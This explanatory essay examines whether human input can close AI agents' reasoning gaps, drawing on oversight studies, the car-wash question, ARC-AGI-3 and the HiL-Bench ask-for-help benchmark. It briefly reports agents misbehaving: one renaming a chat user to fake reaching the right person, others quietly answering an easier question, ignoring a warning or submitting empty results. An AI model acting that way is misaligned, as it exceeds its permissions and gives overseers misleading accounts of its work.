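# Can human contextual knowledge and common sense close the reasoning gaps of AI agents?

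## What the question means and how an answer can be tested

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a laboratory instrument. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called its scaffold. While a chatbot only answers a question, an agent arranging a trip reads the calendar, searches for flights, picks a hotel and pays for it. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake can make all the later ones wrong.

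Some of these wrong choices look strange because almost anyone would have avoided them. Others look reasonable until somebody who knows the office, the client or the dataset explains the problem. Both kinds of error can reveal a reasoning gap, which is a kind of task on which an agent draws wrong conclusions or makes wrong choices that a suitable person would avoid. The usual remedy is to keep a person involved, who may answer the agent's questions, correct a result, change the method or stop the run. Any such input is an intervention. If the person does the work instead of informing the agent, the intervention is a takeover. A takeover may well save the task, but it doesn't show that the agent could have done it with better information.

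### Common sense and contextual knowledge

Common sense is the knowledge and judgement about everyday situations that people expect of nearly any adult. Davis (2012), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, uses a lower standard, defining it as what every schoolchild knows plus the methods for drawing obvious inferences from it. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also works with Amazon, gives the example of a glass of water in Amazon Science's *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI*. People know, almost always without being taught, that sliding the glass along a table leaves the water in it and turning it upside down spills the water.

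Contextual knowledge consists of facts about a particular task, person or organisation (preferences, definitions, history) that general knowledge does not supply. Kearns uses the example of a lock, which Jones (2025) retold for the news site Semafor in *The next AI breakthrough will be how well your agent knows you*. Everyone knows what a lock is for, but only you know when you lock your own office. Jones keeps the office door open for casual work and closes it to concentrate. Somebody else might do the reverse for equally good reasons.

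Contextual knowledge and common sense can lead to opposite decisions. Kearns sometimes leaves his office open and unlocked while he is away, with valuables inside, because he trusts the people on his floor and will be nearby. An agent with excellent common sense but no knowledge of Kearns would wrongly lock the door, and more common sense would not correct the mistake.

Kearns calls such habits "subjective common sense" and doubts that machine learning alone will capture them, since one person's life does not produce enough data to learn from. Models can learn general facts about glasses and tables more easily because the internet holds millions of examples. If he is right, gaps in common sense should shrink as models improve, while gaps in contextual knowledge should remain until someone supplies the missing information. This is an argument in an essay, not an experimental result, and Jones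 raises the possibility that agents will learn habits by watching people over time. Kearns also notes that people follow their own rules about doors without thinking and have trouble putting them into words, which makes the rules hard to give to an agent. The same is true of rules about passwords, which a person may share with friends for a streaming service but never for a bank account.

### What has to hold for a person to close a gap

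A person closes a reasoning gap only if four things are all true:

1. The failure comes from something the person knows and the agent lacks.
2. The agent or the person notices in time.
3. The person's input is right.
4. The agent uses it.

Suppose an agent controls the electronic locks in Kearns's building and locks his door whenever the room is empty. If the cause is a fault in the lock's software, explaining his habits to the agent won't help. If the cause is that the agent doesn't know his habits, either it has to realise that it should ask, or Kearns has to notice the problem before a student arrives to a locked door. He may then describe his habits wrongly, for the reason he himself gives. Even a correct description is useless if the agent acknowledges it but locks the door again the next day.

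Researchers can test fairly directly whether an agent failed because it lacked information. In a full-information condition, the agent starts the test with everything a person could have told it. If it still fails, the cause is something other than missing information, and answering its questions will not close that part of the gap.

An agent that ignores human input also avoids the mistakes in it, so using more of the input does not always improve results. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one language model answered questions and a reviewer, also a language model, accepted or rejected the answers. When the answering model reviewed its own work, it caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The damage stayed small only because the answering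 model repeated its correct answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. If it had complied every time, its accuracy would have fallen below its accuracy without review. The experiment involved no people, so the percentages do not carry over to human reviewers, though the same mechanism could apply to them.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a related list. It holds that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the relevant knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. These are all properties of the overseer, and an overseer who has all four may still be unable to help if the agent's failure has nothing to do with what they know. The list above therefore starts with the source of the failure. The four conditions in that list, from the source of the failure to the agent's use of the input,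 are the test for each of the eight cases that follow.

### When a person's help raises accuracy

Even a knowledgeable person who corrects some of an agent's wrong results also makes some of its right results wrong. The correction rate, r, is the share of the agent's wrong results that the person corrects, and the harm rate, s, is the share of its right results that the person makes wrong. Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, keeps r low, while needless changes raise s.

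Let p be the probability that the agent alone is right. Of the results that were right, a share 1 − s survives the person's attention. Of the results that were wrong, a share r gets repaired. So:

joint accuracy = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting p gives the change the person makes, (1 − p)r − ps, which is positive only when p is below r/(r + s).

In an illustrative case, a person repairs 30% of an agent's failures (r = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its successes (s = 0.05). If the agent alone gets 600 of 1,000 tasks right, the person repairs 120 of the 400 failures and spoils 30 of the successes, so accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.69. If the agent alone gets 900 right, the person repairs 30 of the 100 failures and spoils 45 of the successes, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885. The person is equally skilful in both cases, but the more accurate agent leaves fewer failures to repair and more successes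 to spoil. At these rates, the person's repairs and errors cancel out when the agent's own accuracy is about 0.857.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, applies the same accounting to systems where one model call revises the output of another, and shows that the requirement rises steeply with the agent's accuracy. When the agent is right 75 percent of the time, the correction rate has to exceed three times the harm rate. At 95 percent, it has to exceed nineteen times the harm rate, so a reviewer who spoils more than about one right answer in nineteen cannot improve accuracy, even by correcting every error.

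The illustrative example holds r and s fixed while p varies, but in practice r and s may change too. Reitich gave the model Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another model, Mistral, to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama then corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852. Both rates changed along with the starting accuracy. A correction rate is therefore specific to the helper, the agent and the set of tasks, and it would be a mistake to apply a rate from one study to another.

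Similar numbers exist for people. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects seven clinical studies in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then made a final decision. The AI was a diagnostic aid, not an agent, and in some of the studies the researchers simulated it. The paper's counts are detailed enough to work out r and s, and the table gives them for two of the studies.

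| | Knee MRI scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (p) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Doctors alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Correction rate (r) | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Harm rate (s) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Break-even value of p | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Doctors with AI | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two thirds of the AI's errors but also overturned a fifth of its correct answers, and they did worse overall than the AI alone. The endoscopists corrected a smaller share of errors but overturned few correct answers, and they did better than the AI alone. A study that reported only the errors people caught would wrongly rank the radiologists higher.

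### Why three comparisons are needed

The endoscopists and their AI did better together than either did alone. This is called complementarity, and to establish it a study has to measure the agent alone, the person alone, and both together.

Comparing a human-AI team only with people working alone can make a loss look like a success. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. In the same experiment's bird-identification task, the AI alone scored 73 percent, people alone 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

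The hotel reviews are closer to the general pattern. Across 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI beat people alone by a fairly large margin (0.64 on Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in units of standard deviation) but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Their newer review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different papers. It found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. The gain is based on 1,955 effect sizes and the shortfall on only 171, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the newer review, with small checks by the authors, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the agreement in direction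 between the two reviews is harder to dismiss.

Neither review settles the question for agents. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. With agents, the AI often does the work and the person supplies a missing fact. There is a theoretical reason to expect better results from this second arrangement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a range of AI capability within which complementarity is possible. Above that range, the best policy is to bypass the person. The range narrows as the overlap between person and AI grows, and contextual knowledge is by definition something the agent does not already have.

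Complementarity is a demanding standard. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a property that a team either achieves or does not. A team that gives up half a point of accuracy fails the standard even if it saves a week of work. Vaccaro and colleagues accept a weaker standard, that the team outperforms the person working alone, for settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

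A team average can also mislead. Suppose one person scores 90 alone, another scores 50, and the AI scores 75. With the AI available, the first person ignores it and scores 90, and the second copies it and scores 75. Their average is now 82.5, higher than the AI's 75 and their average of 70 without it, yet neither person beat the better of their own solo score and the AI's. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) draws this distinction between population and individual complementarity, and treats cases like this one as a selection effect.

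Scores before and after an intervention have to cover the same tasks, and the outcome of each task has to be recorded. Reitich revisits an experiment in which GPT-4 reconsidered its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. Given only those totals, GPT-4 could have corrected from zero to all nine of its original errors and spoiled from eight to seventeen right answers.

A bare record of interventions is even weaker evidence. Suppose a researcher corrects an agent forty times over a month and the project succeeds. The record shows what the researcher thought the agent had got wrong, but not whether the agent would have caught some of those errors itself at the next test. It also doesn't reveal the harm rate, because a correction that replaced a right step with a wrong one looks like all the others. Courts face a similar problem when a judge demands cash bail, because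 nobody observes how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by giving a judge in a Wisconsin county an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of bail hearings and withholding it in the rest. The assessments did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, although the judge agreed with the algorithm somewhat more often after seeing them. Someone who saw only a record of that agreement might have concluded that the advice was useful. The equivalent test for an agent is to rerun it on the same task without intervening, which is easy for a ten-minute coding exercise but hard for a month of research.

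## Everyday questions that people find easy

If agents lack common sense, people would spend the least effort by writing the missing knowledge down once, before any task begins. Researchers tried this for decades before language models existed.

### Common sense written by hand

In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people would improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes his definition, under which a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and is told. McCarthy's example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program receives a few statements in formal logic: the man is at the desk, the desk and his car are at home, and he can walk anywhere in the home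 and drive anywhere in the county. It should derive from these that he can walk to the car and drive it to the airport.

The derivation works only because McCarthy had already picked out the facts that matter. He left out that the car has fuel and that the road is open, and nobody could list every such condition. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is that a program also has to know what an action leaves unchanged. Driving to the airport moves the car and the suitcase in it but not the desk, and nobody can write out everything that each action doesn't change.

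The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 and tried to overcome the problem by giving a program a vast number of facts and rules. He wanted to include the knowledge that an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. His staff spent decades writing this knowledge in a formal language. But a rule about water that holds in a kitchen fails in a freezer, and almost any rule can fail in a novel, so the team had to divide the rules into separate contexts with their own assumptions. The program then needed to pick the right context, which itself takes common sense.

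Open Mind Common Sense, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, replaced the specialists with volunteers and the formal language with ordinary English. More than 15,000 people typed over a million statements into its website. This made the knowledge much cheaper to collect, but it was no easier for a program to use. For example, a program can't learn from the sentence "a car wash cleans cars" when that fact matters or what follows from it.

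Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Ernest Davis built a formal logical model of how people reason about containers when they have incomplete information. Marcus recalls in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that even this small part of common sense required information about objects, their history, time, geometry and actions. He and Davis call their own solution "hardly elegant".

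Language models learn this knowledge from text, so nobody has to enter it fact by fact. But having it doesn't guarantee that they apply it at the right moment.

### The car wash

In early 2026 a question about a car wash spread across the internet. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon. A user who wants to wash their car asks, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The man who posted the question had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

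Four answers prove little, since a model can respond differently each time. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave the question to 53 models without any other instructions. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. Of the 530 answers, 106 (20 percent) were right. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

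A right answer did not always come from sound reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" in the first run because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but chose "walk".

Wunderlich works for Opper, a company that sells tools for giving models extra context, so Opper benefits if models look unreliable without it. But he published every run, and he considered an objection that most people who shared the question ignored, that humans might fail too. Rapidata, which collects human judgements, asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better.

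The adults who answered incorrectly, more than a quarter of the total, probably don't all think they can wash a car without bringing it. According to a Hacker News commenter relaying Rapidata's explanation, the questions appear in mobile apps as an alternative to watching an ad. If everyone who read the question properly got it right and the rest tapped a button at random, the random group would be 57 percent of respondents. That share is high, but perhaps possible among people who want to get back to a game. Others may have thought the question was whether such a short drive is worth the trouble. Either way, people who answer quickly and without much interest are an unreliable source of common sense, and many people who supervise agents work this way.

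The models may lack the relevant fact, or they may have it and fail to use it. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models leaned towards each answer at different distances, for both the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short way is sensible. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, but none of the seven did. Mentioning the car wash shifted their preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which the distance could still outweigh. The models therefore responded to the purpose of the trip, but only as one consideration among others. When the researchers hid the distance, every model moved towards "drive".

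Small changes in a test can also change which models pass. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings of the question when the distance was 100 metres. In Wunderlich's test, where the distance was 50 metres, it was right in one of ten runs.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, extended the idea to 1,145 questions, each with an impossible plan hidden among numbers that prompt a calculation. For example, a user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon or light a lighter 50 metres under water. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent, and eight models did so in less than 30 percent. Some models mentioned the problem and then helped anyway. When Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked again,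 either pointing out the trap or asking about the relevant fact on its own, more than 90 percent of the answers became correct.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the framing of the task suppresses it. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they asked again only where a model had already mentioned the problem. Between 29 and 60 percent of the same four models' answers never mentioned it, and in those cases the models might lack the knowledge. The scores also don't measure how often models fail in daily life, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had got wrong. They tested no people. GPT-5.5 has since had two successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

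If a model already has the knowledge it needs, a person might only need to tell the model to use it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car-wash question right in all 100 runs when a short set of instructions made it lay out the situation and the task before answering. The instructions worked much less well inside the long prompts of a working product, where the model was right in none of 20 runs with one version and six of 20 with another. Wu and colleagues also got better results by telling models to check first whether a plan was feasible. However, their questions all contained a trap, so a model that treated every request as suspect would also have scored well. Measuring how often such an instruction does harm would require ordinary questions without traps.

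### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better measure of progress, since testers have run the same set of problems on people and on successive models. It is a collection of small games on a grid of coloured squares (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Players can press a few keys or click on a square, but they have to find out what the keys do and how to win by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they rely only on ideas such as that objects persist, collide and fall, or that some of them pursue goals. This is a narrower kind of common sense than knowing about car washes, but an agent needs it in an unfamiliar place.

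An AI scores higher if it solves a game in fewer moves. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes 100 moves where a person took 10 earns (10/100)², or 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

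When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 percent according to the paper's April revision. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, using two different scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses.

| Model and date | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
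|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It discards the model's private reasoning after each move and drops the oldest part of the game record when the record gets too long, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other harness preserves the private reasoning between moves and condenses a long record instead of cutting it off. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, but this comparison mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of a better memory. On the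 same harness, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones behind the scores in the table, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI turned on the two memory features without changing the model. A good part of what looked like poor reasoning was forgetfulness caused by the scaffold, and explaining the games would not have fixed it. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the harness with memory is arguably fairer for comparing Sol with people, though it is worse for comparing models.

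When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the play records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent. People are still far cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's score of 62.7 percent cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or around $475 per game.

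Hints from people closed the gap only in games they happened to fit. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around strategies for a few of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in one game, but in another the model scored 0 with or without it.

Astra received no such hints, and no person helped it while it played. With its memory features on, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. So whatever earlier models lacked, a person did not have to supply it during the task. If a person had explained each game to Opus 4.6 in March, its score would probably have risen a great deal, and anyone watching would have concluded that the agent needed human common sense. By September, such help had lost most of its value, at least for games of this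 kind.

There are reasons to interpret the rise cautiously. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had been trained, by accident or on purpose, on a lot of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours without being given it. A developer could prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 by generating thousands of similar games. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. ARC Prize also points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and a definite end, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

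### How much common sense people share

A supervisor who applies common sense to an agent's work is applying their own version of it. How much that version differs from other people's was largely a matter of opinion until 2024, when Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, published *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They used ratings by 2,046 people of 4,407 statements, ranging from plain facts to proverbs and political claims. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

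The second question matters because common sense is useful for dealing with others only if people know that they share it. Whiting and Watts count a statement as commonsensical if people agree about it and are aware that they agree. Take "Experience is imperative to run a country", which Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, use as an example. Of 22 people, 19 agreed with it (86 percent) and 21 expected most others to agree (95 percent). The consensus score is twice the distance of the first share from an even split, which comes to 0.73. The awareness score is the share who predicted the majority correctly, 0.95. The overall score is their geometric mean:

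√(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83

Plainly worded, factual statements about the physical world scored highest. People who were good at reading others' emotions tended to have more common sense by this measure, while age and gender made no difference, according to the abstract reprinted by Lewis (2024) in *Who Knows*.

Whiting and Watts also looked for common sense that whole groups share. They measured it with two numbers, where p is the fraction of people in a group and q is the fraction of claims that everyone in the group agrees on. Only small groups agreed on more than a small share of the claims, whereas both numbers could be close to one if everyone had the same common sense. This result depends partly on a model trained to predict missing answers, because no one rated all 4,407 claims. But people disagreed in the raw answers too. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success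 is showing up."

Nguyen and colleagues gave the same two questions to 35 language models. A model's consensus score was the share of statements on which it agreed with the human majority, and its awareness score was the share on which it correctly predicted the majority's view. They again took the geometric mean of the two scores. Random guessing would score about 50 percent. The models averaged 71.9 percent, and 25 of the 35 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 percent of people, while Claude 3 Opus, a much more capable model in most respects, scored higher than only about a third of them. Within a family of models, one ten times as large scored 8.6 percentage points higher on average.

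Most of these models are now old, and the test favours conventional opinions over correct ones. A model loses points for doubting a proverb that 57 percent of people like. Nearly all the models did much better on factual statements and on statements about the physical world. All the raters were English speakers living in the United States, so a majority elsewhere might have disagreed with them.

When Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the people into two halves and scored every statement separately in each half, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.60. So two supervisors may well give an agent opposite corrections about manners, money or what counts as success, each convinced that the answer is obvious. They are much less likely to disagree about whether a shirt belongs in a wardrobe. Human common sense is most dependable on physical facts, including those in the car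 wash question, which most people answered correctly.

### Marcus's objection and the recent gains

In their essay from the end of 2024, Marcus and Davis argue that common sense will not emerge just from more text and video. Developers can fix any single mistake, but new ones keep turning up because nobody has found a general solution. Marcus and Davis expected agents to work badly until there was major progress on common sense, which might require a very different approach to AI.

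TheAgentCompany is a simulated workplace with 175 tasks of the kind that office workers do. The best model at the time completed 24 percent of them. One agent had to write its answers to a file called answer.docx and filled it with plain text, although the .docx extension indicates a Word document. Another asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, received a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. A third could not find the person it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match.

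Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from half a percent to 62.7% in six months, which counts against the view that progress on such basic abilities had stalled or that current methods have reached their limit. Marcus and Davis say these methods fall short on reasoning about objects that interact in space and persist over time. The benchmark's games require that kind of reasoning, though only on a flat grid with simple rules.

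The car wash question supports their view because it appeared more than a year after the essay, it needed no specialist knowledge, and most of the leading models failed it. But anyone who searches long enough will find questions that any system gets wrong, people included, and a collection of failures doesn't show how common they are. To show that the deficit is as large as Marcus believes, researchers would have to give models and attentive people the same everyday questions, not chosen for difficulty, and repeat the test as new models appear.

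Even if he is right about the deficit, a person can't necessarily make up for it easily. One sentence from a colleague could have prevented the mistake with answer.docx. But the agent didn't detect that anything was unclear, so it didn't ask, and the colleague would have had to be watching while it worked.

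## Coding and database agents that can ask a person

Many coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, now have a tool for asking a person when something is unclear. The tool should matter most for contextual knowledge, such as a company's definition of an "active customer".

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents use such a tool. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers. Every task in their benchmark, HiL-Bench, lacks something the agent needs and can get only by asking.

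### Hidden information and a way to ask

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are software tasks, in which the agent changes a large program until it passes tests the agent can't see. The other half are database tasks, in which the agent translates an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Trinh and colleagues took the tasks from two older benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD, and kept those that leading models could usually solve.

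Human annotators then removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each task's instructions, 1,131 in total. Trinh and colleagues call each of these flaws a blocker. About 42 percent are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36 percent are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22 percent are contradictions. One request is for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in southern California, and another is for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

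The annotators had to make sure that the agent could neither find the answer in the files nor guess it. They rejected blockers with a conventional answer, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced programmer would assume it. The missing information is therefore almost purely contextual knowledge. Noticing that it is missing can be a matter of common sense, since nearly any adult who reads the request about patients will see that something is wrong with it.

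The agent asks questions by calling a tool named ask_human. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, stands in for the human and compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer; otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". Every agent starts with an instruction that a knowledgeable collaborator is available and that it should use the tool for anything it can't work out from its surroundings, according to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

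Trinh and colleagues ran each model without the tool, with the tool, and in a full-information condition where the agent had every answer from the start. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct. By design, the person has the missing knowledge and answers correctly, so the experiment tests whether the agent notices the blocker and uses the answer.

Agents usually have to start work before they can notice what information is missing. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11 percent of the blockers when it had only the request and the ask_human tool, and about 61 percent when it could also access the database. An agent that asked all its questions before starting work would therefore miss most of what it needed to know.

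### From a request to a wrong query

In one recorded run, GPT-5.4 received a database request that mentioned "stable economic conditions", a phrase that matched no column. According to the notes it was given on how the business defines its terms, a measure called economic_resilience does not exist in the production database. The agent matched the phrase to economic_resilience anyway, built its query on the nonexistent column, and failed the task.

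The agent could have asked which column and which cutoff define stable economic conditions. If the question had matched a blocker, the tool would have returned the definition, and the agent could have put it into the query. A database task has about four blockers, and the agent would have had to resolve the others the same way, because one wrong filter makes the result wrong.

Missing information explains only part of this failure, because the agent acted against a plain warning already in the notes. Such an agent might also mishandle a person's answer.

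In another run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. It had replaced the question with an easier one, so it had no reason to ask for help. A person comparing the query with the request could have caught the mistake without knowing anything about the company.

### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything, which would take longer than doing the job by hand. Trinh and colleagues therefore use two measures. Recall is the share of a task's blockers that the agent asks about. Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Ask-F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

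Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions and hits four of them. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 percent, and its precision is 4/50, or 8 percent. So:

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.145

The ordinary average of 8 and 80 percent would be 44 percent, which is too high for an agent that would be so frustrating to work with. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. An agent that found the same four blockers with four questions would score 0.89.

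Ask-F1 scores only the agent's questions. An agent can ask good questions and still misuse the answers, so we still need the share of tasks passed to judge whether asking helped.

### Results with and without the answers

Without the tool, models passed at most about 5 percent of the tasks, because Trinh and colleagues discarded any task that models could solve more often than that by guessing. The table gives the other two conditions.

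| | Passed with full information | Passed with the tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
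| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7 percent of database tasks with full information, but only 39.3 percent when it had to ask a person for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0 to 5.3 percent, hardly better than its score with no one to ask. On software tasks, no model passed more than 9.4 percent with the tool for asking a person.

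Even with all the information a perfectly informed colleague could provide, the models failed 9 to 14 percent of the time on database tasks and 15 to 33 percent of the time on software tasks.

The scores with the tool are so low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose an agent has a 0.61 probability of finding each blocker in a four-blocker task, independently of the others. It would find all four in 0.61⁴, or 14 percent, of attempts, and its probability of succeeding at least once in three attempts would be 1 − 0.86³, or 36 percent. That is close to the 39.3 percent Claude Opus 4.6 achieved, so an agent can find most blockers and still fail most tasks. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives less than 1 percent, far below its actual 17.3 percent, so its successful questions must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

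Trinh and colleagues suggest that models ask less usefully in software tasks than in database tasks because they know ordinary programming practice so well. When they hit a blocker, they assume whatever programmers usually do, and the result looks plausible. A database term such as "overcrowded school" more obviously needs a local definition. Trinh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the car wash question in one respect, since there too models followed a familiar pattern (walking short distances) and overlooked the detail that mattered.

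### How each family of models failed

Trinh and colleagues had another language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and they spot-checked its work. The GPT models mostly failed by confidently applying a false belief, which accounted for 76 to 88 percent of their reasoning failures on database tasks without the tool. With the tool, they asked only one or two questions per task. It barely changed how they failed, because they seldom detected a problem.

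Claude Opus 4.6 was better at recognising problems than at acting on them. In some runs it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Trinh and colleagues report that such cases made up 45 percent of the failures in which Claude pursued the wrong objective, but that is only nine of 20 runs. Claude also tended to keep exploring. In 33 of the 40 runs where it failed at using its tools, it never made the decisive call, such as running the query.

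Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when it could ask a person about database tasks. Runs in which it stalled fell from 28 to three, and runs with a wrong call fell from 19 to 14. Trinh and colleagues report that wrong calls rose from 38 to 82 percent of its tool failures, and they conclude that access to a person prompted Gemini to act, but mostly wrongly. The counts support a more favorable reading, since wrong calls became a larger share only because stalling almost disappeared. Gemini showed no such improvement on software tasks.

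A supervisor would need to check the assumptions behind a GPT model's confident report, because the report gives no hint that a definition is missing. With Claude, reading the reasoning could be enough, since the doubt is sometimes written there.

### What the simulated colleague leaves out

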